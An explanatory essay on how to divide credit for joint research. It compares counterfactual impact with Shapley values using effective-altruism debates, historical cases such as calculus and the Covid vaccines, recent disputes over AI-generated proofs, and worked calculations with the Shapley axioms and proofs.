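# Dividing credit for joint research: counterfactual impact and Shapley values

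## Two answers to the question of who deserves credit

Dividing credit for joint research means saying how much of a result's value each contributor is responsible for. The contributors usually play different roles. A foundation pays for a project, a laboratory houses it, several researchers do the work, and all of them rely on earlier findings by people they may never have met. Most discussion concerns two methods. A contributor's *counterfactual impact* is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without that contributor, with everyone else free to react. The *Shapley value*, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the value a contributor adds on joining the group, averaged over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined.

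Each method gives each contributor a number, in a unit that suits the result, such as lives, dollars or months of progress. The two numbers often differ widely, and neither measures talent or effort. If someone works brilliantly for years on a theorem that a rival would have published the same week, the counterfactual impact of those years is close to zero.

### Two groups that need each other

Suppose two groups together produce a result worth 100. Group A builds a dataset and group B builds the method for analysing it. Neither the dataset nor the method is of any use without the other, and nobody else could supply either. A *player* is a person, organisation or system that we count as a contributor in the calculation, so this example has two players.

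The counterfactual impact of group A is the value produced with it minus the value produced without it. If group A is removed, group B has nothing to analyse and there is no result, so group A's impact is 100 − 0 = 100. The same subtraction gives 100 for group B. The two impacts sum to 200, although the result is worth only 100.

Both subtractions are correct, but adding their results is a mistake because they use different comparisons. Group A's figure compares the actual world with one that still contains group B, while group B's figure compares it with one that still contains group A. Finding the impact of the two groups together requires removing both at once, which gives 100.

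A comment on Joey Savoie's post *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018) makes this argument with an invented donor called Darren. The post is part of a debate in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. Darren gives $1 million to effective charities over a lifetime, but would have given nothing without Giving What We Can, an organisation that recruits donors and, in the example, moves nobody else's money. Darren and the organisation each have a counterfactual impact of $1 million, and their joint impact is also $1 million. The commenter concludes that the individual figures are right, and that it is a mistake to assume they must add up to the joint figure.

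### Two groups that could each have done it alone

Isaac Newton began work on a form of calculus in 1666. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz published first, and their supporters fought for years over who had invented it. Historians now generally hold that the two men developed their ideas independently. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) uses the case as an example of counterfactual impact going wrong. Without Newton, the world would still have had calculus from Leibniz, and vice versa. If calculus is worth 100, each man's counterfactual impact is 100 − 100 = 0, so their impacts sum to 0 even though they invented calculus.

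This is an *overdetermined result*, meaning one that would have occurred even if any one of its contributors had been absent. Assigning each man zero counterfactual impact is a simplification, since the loss of either might have delayed calculus or changed its form. Harms can also be overdetermined. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with the first release causing all the damage. Each person's counterfactual harm is zero, because the other nine would have released it anyway.

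Philosophers knew the puzzle well before that. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes two people who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither shooter makes a difference to whether the victim dies. Parfit kept the counterfactual test for single acts and added the principle that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Each shooter's individual impact is still zero, and responsibility for the death belongs to the pair instead of being split in half between them.

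Dividing each contributor's counterfactual impact by the number of contributors fixes the measure in only some cases. It works for the dataset and the method, where each contributor has an impact of 100 and so gets 50. But Newton and Leibniz each have an impact of zero, so dividing by two still gives them no credit.

### How the Shapley value arrives at 50

Calculating the Shapley value takes more information than the two subtractions did. A *coalition* is any subset of the players, including subsets that never worked together, and its value is what its members would have achieved without the other players. With two players, there are four coalitions, including the empty one. A *marginal contribution* is the increase in value when one player joins a coalition.

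In the dataset and method example, if group A comes first, it adds nothing, because a dataset alone is worth 0, and group B then adds 100. If group B comes first, the contributions swap, so each group adds 50 on average. In the calculus example, whoever comes first adds 100 and whoever comes second adds nothing, so the average is again 50.

| | Both groups necessary | Either group sufficient |
|---|---|---|
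| Value of nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Value of A alone | 0 | 100 |
| Value of B alone | 0 | 100 |
| Value of A and B together | 100 | 100 |
| Counterfactual impact of each | 100 | 0 |
| Sum of the counterfactual impacts | 200 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 50 | 50 |
| Sum of the Shapley values | 100 | 100 |

The orders in this calculation are hypothetical and don't depend on who actually started first. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) defines the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Sempere considers it an advantage that real timing doesn't affect the result. Suppose that two donors must each give $1,000 before a $2,000 project can go ahead. A donor who waits until the other has paid can take the first gift for granted and claim credit for the whole benefit. Averaging over both orders removes this reward for waiting.

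The split is even in these cases because the players are symmetric. Unequal players receive unequal shares. Suppose group A would produce 60 on its own, group B would produce nothing on its own, and the two would produce 100 together. A adds 60 if it comes first and 100 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 80. B adds 0 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 20. Their counterfactual impacts are 100 and 40, which sum to 140.

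The Shapley value also doesn't show how much would be lost if a contributor left. Group A and Newton both get 50 in the table, but the whole result of the dataset project would be lost without group A, while nothing would be lost from calculus without Newton. A funder deciding whether to keep paying one of the groups would want to know this first.

### Four uses of a credit figure

People want credit figures for at least four purposes: choosing the next action, reporting a total, rewarding contributors, and judging a track record. The best method may depend on the purpose, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from writers who have different purposes in mind.

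Someone choosing where to send a grant or which job to take wants to know how the world will differ depending on the choice, which is a counterfactual comparison. Parfit's rescue cases show that a person who instead maximises their share of the total benefit can let people die whom another choice would have saved. The comparison is harder when the other parties are undecided and may respond to the choice.

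In annual reports, though, taking full credit can mislead donors. Savoie observes that five people or organisations may all have been necessary for one event, and that if each takes full credit, the effective altruism movement as a whole takes 500 percent. Each report is accurate about its own organisation, but a donor who adds them up will overestimate the movement's impact. Shapley values avoid this because they sum to the total.

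Rewards such as prizes, bonuses and authorship also affect what people do next time. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes giving an AI system substantive scientific credit only if, among other conditions, it contributed "in a way without which the discovery would probably not have occurred". That condition would deny credit to both Newton and Leibniz, who developed calculus independently, and so would weaken the incentive to do such work. Rules that divide the total credit can also create bad incentives. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, consider an author who can either write a poor version of a result alone or write a far better version whose value comes entirely from a colleague's earlier work. Any rule that meets a few standard fairness conditions, including the Shapley value, gives the author full credit for the poor version and none for the better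 one, so an author who wants credit will write the poor version.

Judgments of a track record can depend on whether they use what people knew at the time or what happened later. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a post from the effective altruism debate, uses the example of the three main Western Covid-19 vaccines, from Oxford–AstraZeneca, Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna. The counterfactual value of each looks tiny in hindsight, since the other two would have been available anyway. But if each team has an independent 50 percent chance of success before the work starts, and the other two are certain to try, the chance that a given team is the only one to succeed is one in eight. Its expected counterfactual impact is therefore 12.5 percent of the value of a vaccine. A commenter's formula puts each team's expected Shapley value at 7/24, or about 29 percent, before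 costs. The three Shapley shares sum to 87.5 percent, the chance that at least one team succeeds, while the three counterfactual figures sum to only 37.5 percent. The near-zero hindsight value is plainly the worst of these numbers for judging whether the teams decided well, because no team could have known that the others would succeed.

Some evaluators prefer to avoid the word "credit". One commenter on Savoie's post had asked policy organisations how much credit they should take for a change in the law, received answers such as "40%", and could not work out what the answers meant. The commenter found it more useful to ask when the change would have happened without them. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research in information theory, similarly calls percentage splits between humans and machines extremely difficult to quantify and also unnecessary, and recommends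 a description of who did what. That seems right for a methods section, but it is less help to a funder with a fixed budget, who has to turn the description into an amount of money.

### From game theory to research credit

Shapley devised the value as a graduate student at Princeton, as a way to distribute payoffs fairly in a game with many players, according to a biography by INFORMS, an operations research society. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, records that it has since become central to cooperative game theory and has been applied to economic and political models. Moral philosophers took up a related question separately. In 1984 Parfit attacked what he called the "Share-of-the-Total View", on which each of five rescuers who together save a hundred lives counts as saving twenty. In May 2018 Savoie raised the problem in a post about charities that were publishing estimates of their own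 impact, and some of those who replied suggested Shapley values as the remedy. Sempere made the full case the following year, concluding that optimising for Shapley value is "less wrong" than optimising for counterfactual impact. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism* went further, describing the Shapley value as "indisputably correct" for situations with cooperation, and some readers objected by pointing to cases where everyone else's decision is already settled. In 2026 several papers turned to credit for research itself. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) models a scientific article as a cooperative game in which the cited works are players, and finds that computing the exact Shapley value for this game is infeasible. Doron-Arad and Mossel ask whether credit should go only to the work that a result used or also to work that offered another route. Their example is the sum of the inverse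 squares, which Euler derived in 1735 with Newton's identities and which a later proof obtains from the Pythagorean theorem.

By then, mathematicians were arguing about real cases. In November 2026 a committee of physicists reviewed an AI proof from OpenAI that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. In its statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reported that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited". The proof needed that work, much as the method in the example above needed the dataset.

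A dispute two months earlier is harder to classify. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed at Anthropic, had worked privately on closely related equations for about a year, with the help of AI models. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that Buckmaster says the pair had key results on 15 August, while OpenAI says its agents started on 1 September, after the company heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been resolved, and finished on 5 September. If OpenAI would have made the same attempt that week anyway, the proof would have arrived at about the same time without Buckmaster and Alpöge. If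 the rumours came from their work and prompted the attempt, OpenAI would not have had its proof in September without them, and their counterfactual impact includes most of the value of having it then.

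## Estimating what would have happened without a contributor

How much of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is due to Buckmaster and Alpöge depends on what OpenAI would have done that September if the two had never worked on the equations. Nobody can observe that world, so their counterfactual impact is always an estimate. Making one takes five steps:

1. Fix the contribution, such as a grant, a paper, a year of someone's work or the whole existence of an organisation.
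2. Describe the actual world, including the date of the result and its quality.
3. Describe a world that is the same up to the moment of the contribution and then lacks it.
4. Work out how everybody else would have acted in that second world.
5. Value both worlds in the same unit and subtract the second from the first.

The answer depends on what is removed in the first step. Giving What We Can (GWWC), in its impact evaluation for 2020–2022, compares what happened with its best guess of what would have happened had it never existed. That comparison helps judge whether GWWC has been worth having. A donor with $1,000 to give needs to compare what would happen with and without that $1,000, rather than with and without the whole organisation. GWWC warns that most of its figures are averages, calculated by dividing total benefits by total costs, and that it expects an extra dollar to achieve considerably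 less than the average.

The estimate may also need to include what the contributor would have done with their time instead. Suppose group A, which built the dataset in the earlier example, would otherwise have spent the same two years on a project worth 30. Its decision to build the dataset then added 100 − 30 = 70. To measure what group A's existence added to the field, we would keep the figure at 100, because without the group the other project wouldn't have happened either.

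### Letting the others respond

A common error at the fourth step is to assume that the remaining contributors would have done exactly what they actually did. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a May 2018 post listed on the EA Forum's *Counterfactual reasoning* page, describes this error using three organisations, A, B and C. In the correct comparison, A is removed, and B and C act as they would have acted without it.

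The estimate of a contributor's impact depends on whether we let other people respond to the contributor's absence. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* uses a hypothetical example from Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. A bystander pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR on an injured person, who regains consciousness but has permanent spinal damage because the bystander lacks their training. If we remove the bystander and hold the paramedics' actions fixed, they stand idle and the patient dies, so the bystander seems to have saved a life. If we let the paramedics respond, they revive the patient without the spinal damage, so the bystander did harm.

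Researchers respond to each other in the same way, often by dropping a project when they hear that someone else is ahead. Suppose a third group, C, had planned the same dataset as group A and shelved it after learning of A's work. If we imagine the world without A but hold C's actions fixed, no one produces the dataset, and A's impact is 100. If we let C respond to A's absence, C produces the dataset eighteen months later, so A's impact is only the value of having it sooner.

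Assuming the others would have acted the same way without A can also make A's impact look too small. If A's success drew a fourth group into the field, this assumption wrongly implies that the group would have made its discoveries anyway, so A gets no credit for them. When the other party is a funder, evaluators call this effect leverage, and they call the opposite effect, which makes an impact look too large, funging.

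### Why most research impact is a speed-up

Removing a researcher usually delays a result instead of preventing it, because someone else would eventually have found it. The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases of multiple discovery and proposed that discoveries "are, in principle, potential multiples" (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2014). On this view, a discovery with only one discoverer needs a special explanation. A later dataset from Dean Simonton has 1,434 cases.

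Li, Lin and Wu (*Is Science Inevitable?*, 2025) searched the citations of more than 40 million journal articles for breakthroughs that were made independently more than once. They treated two papers as versions of one breakthrough if both had displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new work without the old. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, and that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when they happen.

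This supports the speed-up model, but "inevitable" is too strong. Finding many multiples can't show that the remaining discoveries would also have had a second discoverer. The definition is also loose. For example, the paper calls Watson and Crick's work on the double helix and Franklin and Gosling's work independent, although Watson and Crick used Franklin's X-ray data and might have been slower without it. Citation methods can also miss real simultaneous discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that the index Li and colleagues rely on can fall from its maximum to its minimum when one of two papers reporting the same discovery cites the other.

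The number of years gained also varies widely between problems. Li and colleagues found that multiples follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few problems have many discoverers, rather than the more even pattern that Merton's model predicts. On a crowded problem, removing one team may delay the result by only weeks. The philosopher Toby Ord gives two extreme cases in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. The phonetic alphabet arose once, while farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever began farming in one place probably only made it happen sooner.

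AI also changes how soon someone else would probably make the same discovery. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will accelerate mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. If mathematical progress became ten times faster, a theorem that someone else would have proved in ten years would be proved in one. An evaluator who estimated a ten-year gap from the historical record would overstate the impact of proving it now.

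### Years gained times value per year

For a result that would have come later anyway, the impact is:

Impact = (years gained × value per year) + lasting difference

Suppose a method is worth 10 a year and arrives two years sooner because of one group. If the later version would have been just as good, the group's impact is 2 × 10 = 20.

Ord derives a more general version for the whole of human history. He plots the value of each moment as a curve over time, so the value of a change is the area between the old and new curves. Moving the curve earlier by a small time δt, with its end date fixed, adds approximately (value per year at the end − value per year now) × δt. A new method produces nothing before its discovery, so the second term is zero and the formula reduces to years gained times value per year. Ord calls such a change an "advancement" and reserves "speed-up" for a lasting increase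 in the pace of progress, but evaluators generally use "speed-up" for an earlier arrival, as this section does.

The shape of the adoption curve between its two ends doesn't affect the total gain from finding a method sooner, which makes the gain easier to estimate when adoption is slow. If a method takes five years to spread, finding it a year sooner makes every stage of that spread happen a year earlier. The total gain is one year of use at the level of full adoption, even though hardly anyone uses the method in its first year.

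The fixed end date matters more. Suppose a benchmark is useful for three years after its release, whenever that is, because everyone has learned to beat it by then. Releasing it a year sooner still gives three useful years, so nothing is gained unless the benchmark is more valuable in those particular years. Bringing a discovery forward can even be harmful. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* considers a technology that leads to human extinction soon after its discovery, so that speeding up progress by a year also brings extinction a year closer.

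The lasting difference is the part of the impact that comes after the date when the result would have arrived anyway. If the first group's method stays in use for twenty years after that date and is worth 0.5 a year more than the rival version would have been, the group's impact rises by 10, from 20 to 30. The lasting difference can also be negative. If the rival version would have been worth 12 a year, but the first group's method became a standard that nobody replaced, the world loses 2 a year for twenty years. The group's impact is then 20 − 40 = −20.

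Differences in the direction a field takes are harder to value. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing gave two accounts of what can be computed, in 1936 and 1937. Without Turing, the field would still have had Church's account, which Li and colleagues suggest could have become dominant. Nobody knows whether computer science would have gone better or worse on that basis.

Two results can be brought forward by the same number of years and have very different impacts, because the value of an earlier answer depends on the question. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group summary of the last chapter of Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, describes discoveries as moving the arrival of information earlier. It adds that an earlier answer doesn't matter much for many questions in mathematics and philosophy but matters a lot for questions about AI safety.

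An error in the number of years by which a contributor sped up a result causes a proportional error in their estimated impact. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?*, which draws mainly on referendums in US states, reports that evaluators usually assume a policy success brings a law forward by about five years, and finds that the effect seems to last much longer. Using five years when the correct figure was fifty would understate the speed-up tenfold. The finding may not apply well to science, where several groups are often working towards the same result.

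### Judging before and after the event

Before a project starts, nobody knows how many years it will gain. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a rival will publish the same method within days and a 50 percent chance that nobody else will find it for ten years. The expected gain is about five years, and the decision whether to start should use that figure. The actual gain will be close to zero if the rival's paper appears and close to ten years if it doesn't, but neither outcome makes the original estimate wrong.

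The case of the three Covid-19 vaccine teams is similar but larger. Each team has an independent 50 percent chance of success, and having at least one vaccine is worth 100 in the table.

| Teams that succeed | Probability | Counterfactual impact of each successful team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | – |
| One | 37.5% | 100 |
| Two | 37.5% | 0 |
| Three | 12.5% | 0 |

The teams each have an expected impact of 12.5, for a total of 37.5. This is 50 less than their joint expected impact of 87.5. The difference comes from the cases where two or three teams succeed, because the world would then still have a vaccine without any one team's work.

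The zeros are correct only if the vaccines are interchangeable, and the real ones were not. David Manheim, who used the example in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, noted that another vaccine added manufacturing capacity. A commenter argued that America, China and Russia would not have freely accepted one another's vaccines.

Manheim thought that the 12.5 percent figure would mislead funders. If a working vaccine is worth only three times the cost of one attempt, an attempt with a 12.5 percent chance of being decisive has an expected return of 0.375 times its cost. Three funders who all reason this way will therefore fund nothing, even though a single attempt would have had an expected return of 1.5 times its cost.

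Toby Crisford, a commenter, replied that 12.5 is correct only if the other two teams are certain to try. If they may hold back for the same reason, the figure is too low. The first team to enter adds 50, the second 25 and the third 12.5. Niki Kotsenko made a related objection to Manheim's total of 37.5, comparing it to concluding that the average input adds nothing because the last one adds nothing.

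In Manheim's example, the second attempt would return only 0.75 of its cost, so the best plan is for exactly one team to try. If each team assumes that the others will try, none will, and if each assumes that the others won't, all three will try and lose money on average. Crisford's solution was for teams with the same goals to talk and agree how many should try.

Following Shapley values would not reliably have produced that agreement. In another of Crisford's examples, success is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. The expected net value is 2 with one or two teams and 1 with three. Vasco Grilo corrected Crisford's Shapley values for this example to one third for each team after costs. If teams take part whenever their Shapley value is positive, all three will do so, and the total will fall to 1. Grilo answered that a positive value only shows that taking part beats doing nothing, and that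 real teams would have other options to weigh. That's true, but in this example doing nothing is the better choice for the third team.

Manheim's stronger point concerned *live decisions*, which other parties have yet to make and which may depend on one's own. A large funder can't assume that it moves last, since others will adjust to its habits over the years. Two other commenters, jh and MichaelStJules, answered that a proper counterfactual estimate already includes those adjustments. Manheim eventually agreed with MichaelStJules that Shapley values "are the wrong tool", but complained that advice to model counterfactuals better amounts to "get the correct answer". The complaint is fair, because step four requires an evaluator to include others' responses but gives no help in predicting them.

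### Why the individual figures cannot be added

Manheim's 37.5 falls short of the true total, and the dataset example overshoots it, because each contributor's impact is measured against a different hypothetical world. The commenter's example of the donor Darren shows why these worlds can't be combined. Darren's impact is measured against a world where he is missing and Giving What We Can carries on. The organisation's impact is measured against a world where it is missing and Darren does whatever he would have done without it. Combining the two is contradictory, because Darren would have to be both missing and acting.

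Individual impacts add up to the total impact when the contributors don't affect one another's results, as with two laboratories working on unrelated diseases. In most joint research the impacts don't add up this way, because the contributors do affect one another's results.

The 2018 post on agents acting in concert also argues that dividing the benefit among the contributors leads to bad decisions. Suppose an election is worth $10 billion and 10 million people vote for the winner, who wins by a single vote. Each of those voters was decisive, so each has a counterfactual impact of $10 billion, while an equal division would give each of them $1,000. Before the election, a voter with a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive can expect to do $10,000 of good. If she multiplies that chance by her $1,000 share instead, she gets a tenth of a cent and stays at home. Critics replied that a voter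 should use either a share of the credit or the chance of changing the outcome, not both. This avoids the tenth-of-a-cent result, but the chance of changing the outcome is still the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to vote.

A commenter raised a better objection by imagining two donors, Alice and Bob, who have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors fund P, each can truthfully claim an impact of 15, because P fails without either of them. If one funds Q and the other R, each can claim only 10, but the total is 20. Donors who want to claim the most impact will therefore fund P, even though it does less good.

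The post's author replied that if Alice can persuade Bob to switch with her, persuading him gains 5 units, and a correct estimate will include that gain. The reply works if Bob can still change his decision. If he has already paid for P and can't get the money back, Alice does best to fund P too, because that yields 15 units rather than 10. The critic accepted that a perfect calculation would get this right, but doubted that organisations were making one.

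### How organisations make the estimate

By 2018, an evaluator at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, had stopped asking policy groups for a percentage and asked for a date instead. A percentage can hide the fact that a group made no difference. If a hundred similar groups campaign for a law and any fifty would have been enough, an equal division gives each group 1 percent of the credit, even though the law would still have passed if any one of them had not campaigned.

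80,000 Hours was using speed-ups at the same time, usually assuming that people who changed career after its advice would have made the same change anyway between six months and four years later. Four years is a tenth of a forty-year career. It rarely claimed more than 30 percent of the impact of a career change or an event, and sometimes subtracted costs that other groups had paid.

Later evaluations make large deductions too. GWWC now estimates that the average person who signs its 10% Pledge donates $100,000 between signing and retirement, and that about $15,000 of this goes to high-impact charities and would not have been given without GWWC. The deductions also allow for donations that come late or go to less effective charities, so the 15 percent ratio doesn't measure counterfactual impact alone.

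For policy work, the difficulty is finding evidence that doesn't come from the organisation under review. *joshcmorrison's quick takes*, a discussion on the EA Forum, quotes a Founders Pledge guide that recommends checking with independent referees and written sources. Another suggestion in the thread is to look at readership. When an article's proposals later become policy, the article was probably part of the cause if many people read it, and probably wasn't if few did. Readership is much weaker evidence about timing, since a widely read article may have appeared a month before the government would have acted anyway.

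## Calculating a Shapley value

Calculating a Shapley value takes more work than making a counterfactual estimate because it requires a value for every coalition of players, after which only arithmetic remains.

Suppose a theory group T, a lab L and an evaluation group E develop a training method together, and the method is worth 100. The lab alone would have produced a cruder version worth 40. With only the theory group's help, the lab's version would have been worth 80, and with only the evaluation group's help, 60. The theory and evaluation groups could have produced nothing without the lab, even together. If v(TL) is the value of the coalition of T and L, and similarly for the others, then v(L) = 40, v(TL) = 80, v(LE) = 60 and v(TLE) = 100, and every other coalition is worth 0.

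Three players can join in six orders. In the order T, L, E, the theory group comes first and adds nothing, the lab then raises the value from 0 to 80, and the evaluation group raises it from 80 to 100.

| Order of joining | T adds | L adds | E adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, L, E | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| T, E, L | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| L, T, E | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| L, E, T | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| E, T, L | 0 | 100 | 0 |
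| E, L, T | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 420 | 60 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 70 | 10 |

The three groups' contributions sum to 100 in each of the six orders, so their averages also sum to 100. The counterfactual impacts are 100 − 60 = 40 for the theory group, 100 − 0 = 100 for the lab and 100 − 80 = 20 for the evaluation group, for a total of 160.

### The formula

Writing out every order soon becomes impractical, since ten players can join in more than 3.6 million orders. The formula saves work by grouping the orders in which the same players come before player i:

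φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ (phi) is the Shapley value of player i, and n is the number of players.
- S is a coalition that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of players in it. The empty coalition counts, with a value of 0.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every such S.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the marginal contribution of i to S.
- The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1.

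The fraction is the share of all orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, arrive before i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, the players after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and there are n! orders altogether.

Four coalitions leave out the theory group (T): the empty one, L, E and LE. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and T adds 0, 40, 0 and 40 to their values. The Shapley value of T is therefore 40/6 + 40/3 = 20, as in the table.

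### Counterfactual comparisons inside the formula

Each marginal contribution in the formula compares what a coalition would achieve with and without player i. When S contains all the other players, the comparison is i's counterfactual impact, as long as v(S) allows for how the others would have reacted to i's absence. This comparison has a weight of 1/n, and in the example it accounts for 13.3 of the theory group's Shapley value of 20.

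If there is only one player, the empty coalition is the only possible S and its weight is 1, so the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact. *Shapley values* points this out and concludes that the Shapley value is best understood as an extension of counterfactuals. The arithmetic is right, but counterfactual impact gets less weight in the Shapley value as players are added. With fifty players, the comparison with everyone else present, which gives the counterfactual impact, has only 2 percent of the weight. The other 98 percent goes to comparisons with smaller groups, most of which never worked on their own.

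In the example, each group's Shapley value is halfway between what it would achieve alone and its counterfactual impact. That is 20 for T (between 0 and 40), 70 for L (between 40 and 100) and 10 for E (between 0 and 20). This shortcut always works for two groups, and it works for more if all the gains from cooperation come from pairs, as they do here. It fails if three groups are all necessary for a result worth 100, because the halfway figure is 50 each and the Shapley value is 33.3.

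### Four axioms

Shapley (1953) asked in *A value for n-person games* what the prospect of playing a game is worth to each player. He derived the answer from three axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable rule for dividing the value must meet. Later writers usually list them as four.

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the value of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive equal shares.
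- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: if we combine two games with the same players by adding their coalition values, each player's share of the combined game is the sum of their shares of the two games.

A "game" is just a list of coalition values. The name "efficiency" can also mislead, because the axiom divides up whatever the whole group achieves, even if some of its members would achieve more in smaller groups (Serrano 2007, *Cooperative Games*).

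Each axiom excludes a rule that meets the other three. Counterfactual impact satisfies symmetry, null player and additivity, but fails efficiency. Splitting the value equally, at 33.3 each, fails only the null player axiom, since a group that contributed nothing would still get a third. If we always add the groups in the order T, L, E and give each one the value it adds, the shares are 0, 80 and 20. This rule fails only symmetry, because when two groups are equally necessary, it gives all of their shared credit to the later one.

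Rescaling counterfactual impacts is not additive. Suppose an evaluator scales the impacts of 40, 100 and 20 down proportionally to sum to 100, giving 25, 62.5 and 12.5. If the lab reports the 40 it could have produced alone as one result and the remaining 60 as another, it gets all 40 for the first. For the second, the counterfactual impacts are 40, 60 and 20, which scale down to 20, 30 and 10. The lab's total rises from 62.5 to 70, although the research hasn't changed. Under an additive rule, the lab can't gain by splitting its report.

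### Why only one rule meets all four

The proof splits a game into simpler games. In each simpler game, a fixed set of players is jointly necessary and nobody else matters. We start with single players, then pairs, then larger coalitions, and assign each coalition its value minus the amounts already assigned to its smaller subsets.

In the example, the lab alone produces 40. The coalition TL is worth 80, so another 40 requires both T and L. LE is worth 60, so 20 requires both L and E. These three amounts sum to 100, the full total, so none of the value requires all three groups.

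| Players required | Value of the piece | T | L | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| T and L | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| L and E | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 70 | 10 |

The axioms determine how to divide each piece. Players outside the required set add nothing to the piece's value, so they get nothing. Players in the set are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, which must sum to the piece's value by efficiency. By additivity, each player's share of the whole game is the sum of their shares of the pieces. Since every game splits into such pieces in exactly one way, at most one rule can satisfy all four axioms. The average over orders satisfies them, so it is the only rule that does.

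A piece can have a negative value. In the calculus example, Newton and Leibniz are each worth 100 alone but only 100 together, so the piece that requires both is worth −100. Each man gets 100 from his own piece and loses 50 on the joint one, which leaves him with 50. Game theorists call these values Harsanyi dividends, and a negative dividend shows that players duplicate each other's work.

### Additivity is not about order

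*Shapley values* makes the common mistake of describing additivity, which it calls linearity, as "order indifference", meaning that it doesn't matter who goes first. The rule that always uses the order T, L, E is additive, but its shares depend entirely on the order. The Shapley value ignores the real order because coalition values contain no dates and the average gives every order the same weight, not because of additivity. The post also wrongly suggests that the null player axiom follows from the other three. The equal split is a counterexample.

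Additivity applies when we combine several results, or several kinds of benefit from one result. If a method saves money and prevents accidents, and we can value both in one unit, we can divide the two benefits separately and add each person's shares. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses a slightly stronger version, under which doubling every coalition value also doubles every share. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, interprets additivity using averages instead of sums. If a coin toss will decide which of two games the players face, each player's value before the toss is the average of their values in the two games.

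The calculation works even if the benefits of different research projects aren't independent. If two papers are worth more together than separately, the evaluator has to count the extra value as a third piece, alongside each paper's own value, before dividing the credit.

### Young's replacement for additivity

Serrano considers additivity the axiom with the least ethical content, "simply a mathematical property to justify simplicity in the computation". The economist Peyton Young does without it in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985), which proves that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity means that a player's share must not fall if the player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same.

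This is an attractive condition for research. If a theorist learns to run experiments and becomes more useful to every team she might join, she shouldn't lose credit. The condition doesn't remove every bad incentive, as Doron-Arad and Mossel's example of the author with the poor version of a result shows.

It also follows that a player who makes the same marginal contributions in two games must get the same share in both. Hart notes that this weaker requirement is enough for the theorem. Rescaled counterfactual impacts don't meet this requirement. The theory group adds the same amount to any given coalition whether or not the lab could have produced 40 alone, but its rescaled share is 25 in one case and 20 in the other.

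The proof first appeared in Young (1982), *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, and uses the same pieces as Shapley's. Here is a simplified version for the three groups. The theory group belongs only to the piece that requires T and L, so deleting the other two pieces changes neither T's marginal contributions nor its share. In the game that remains, E adds nothing to any coalition, so its marginal contributions are the same as in a game where every coalition is worth 0. Efficiency and symmetry give everyone 0 in that game, so E gets 0 here too. T and L then split 40 equally, which gives T 20. The same steps give E 10, and the lab gets the remaining 70 by efficiency. The proof doesn't require adding two games together, so additivity follows from the other conditions.

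### The hardest axiom to defend for research

Young's theorem avoids the complaint about additivity, but it still assumes symmetry, which is harder to defend when the players are researchers. In the earlier dataset example, group C shelved its own plan for the dataset because of A's work. Suppose we count C as a player and ignore any delay. A coalition is then worth 100 if it contains B, which supplies the method, and at least one of A and C. The Shapley values are 66.7 for B and 16.7 each for A and C. Symmetry requires equal shares for A and C because either could have supplied the dataset, even though A spent two years building it and C built nothing.

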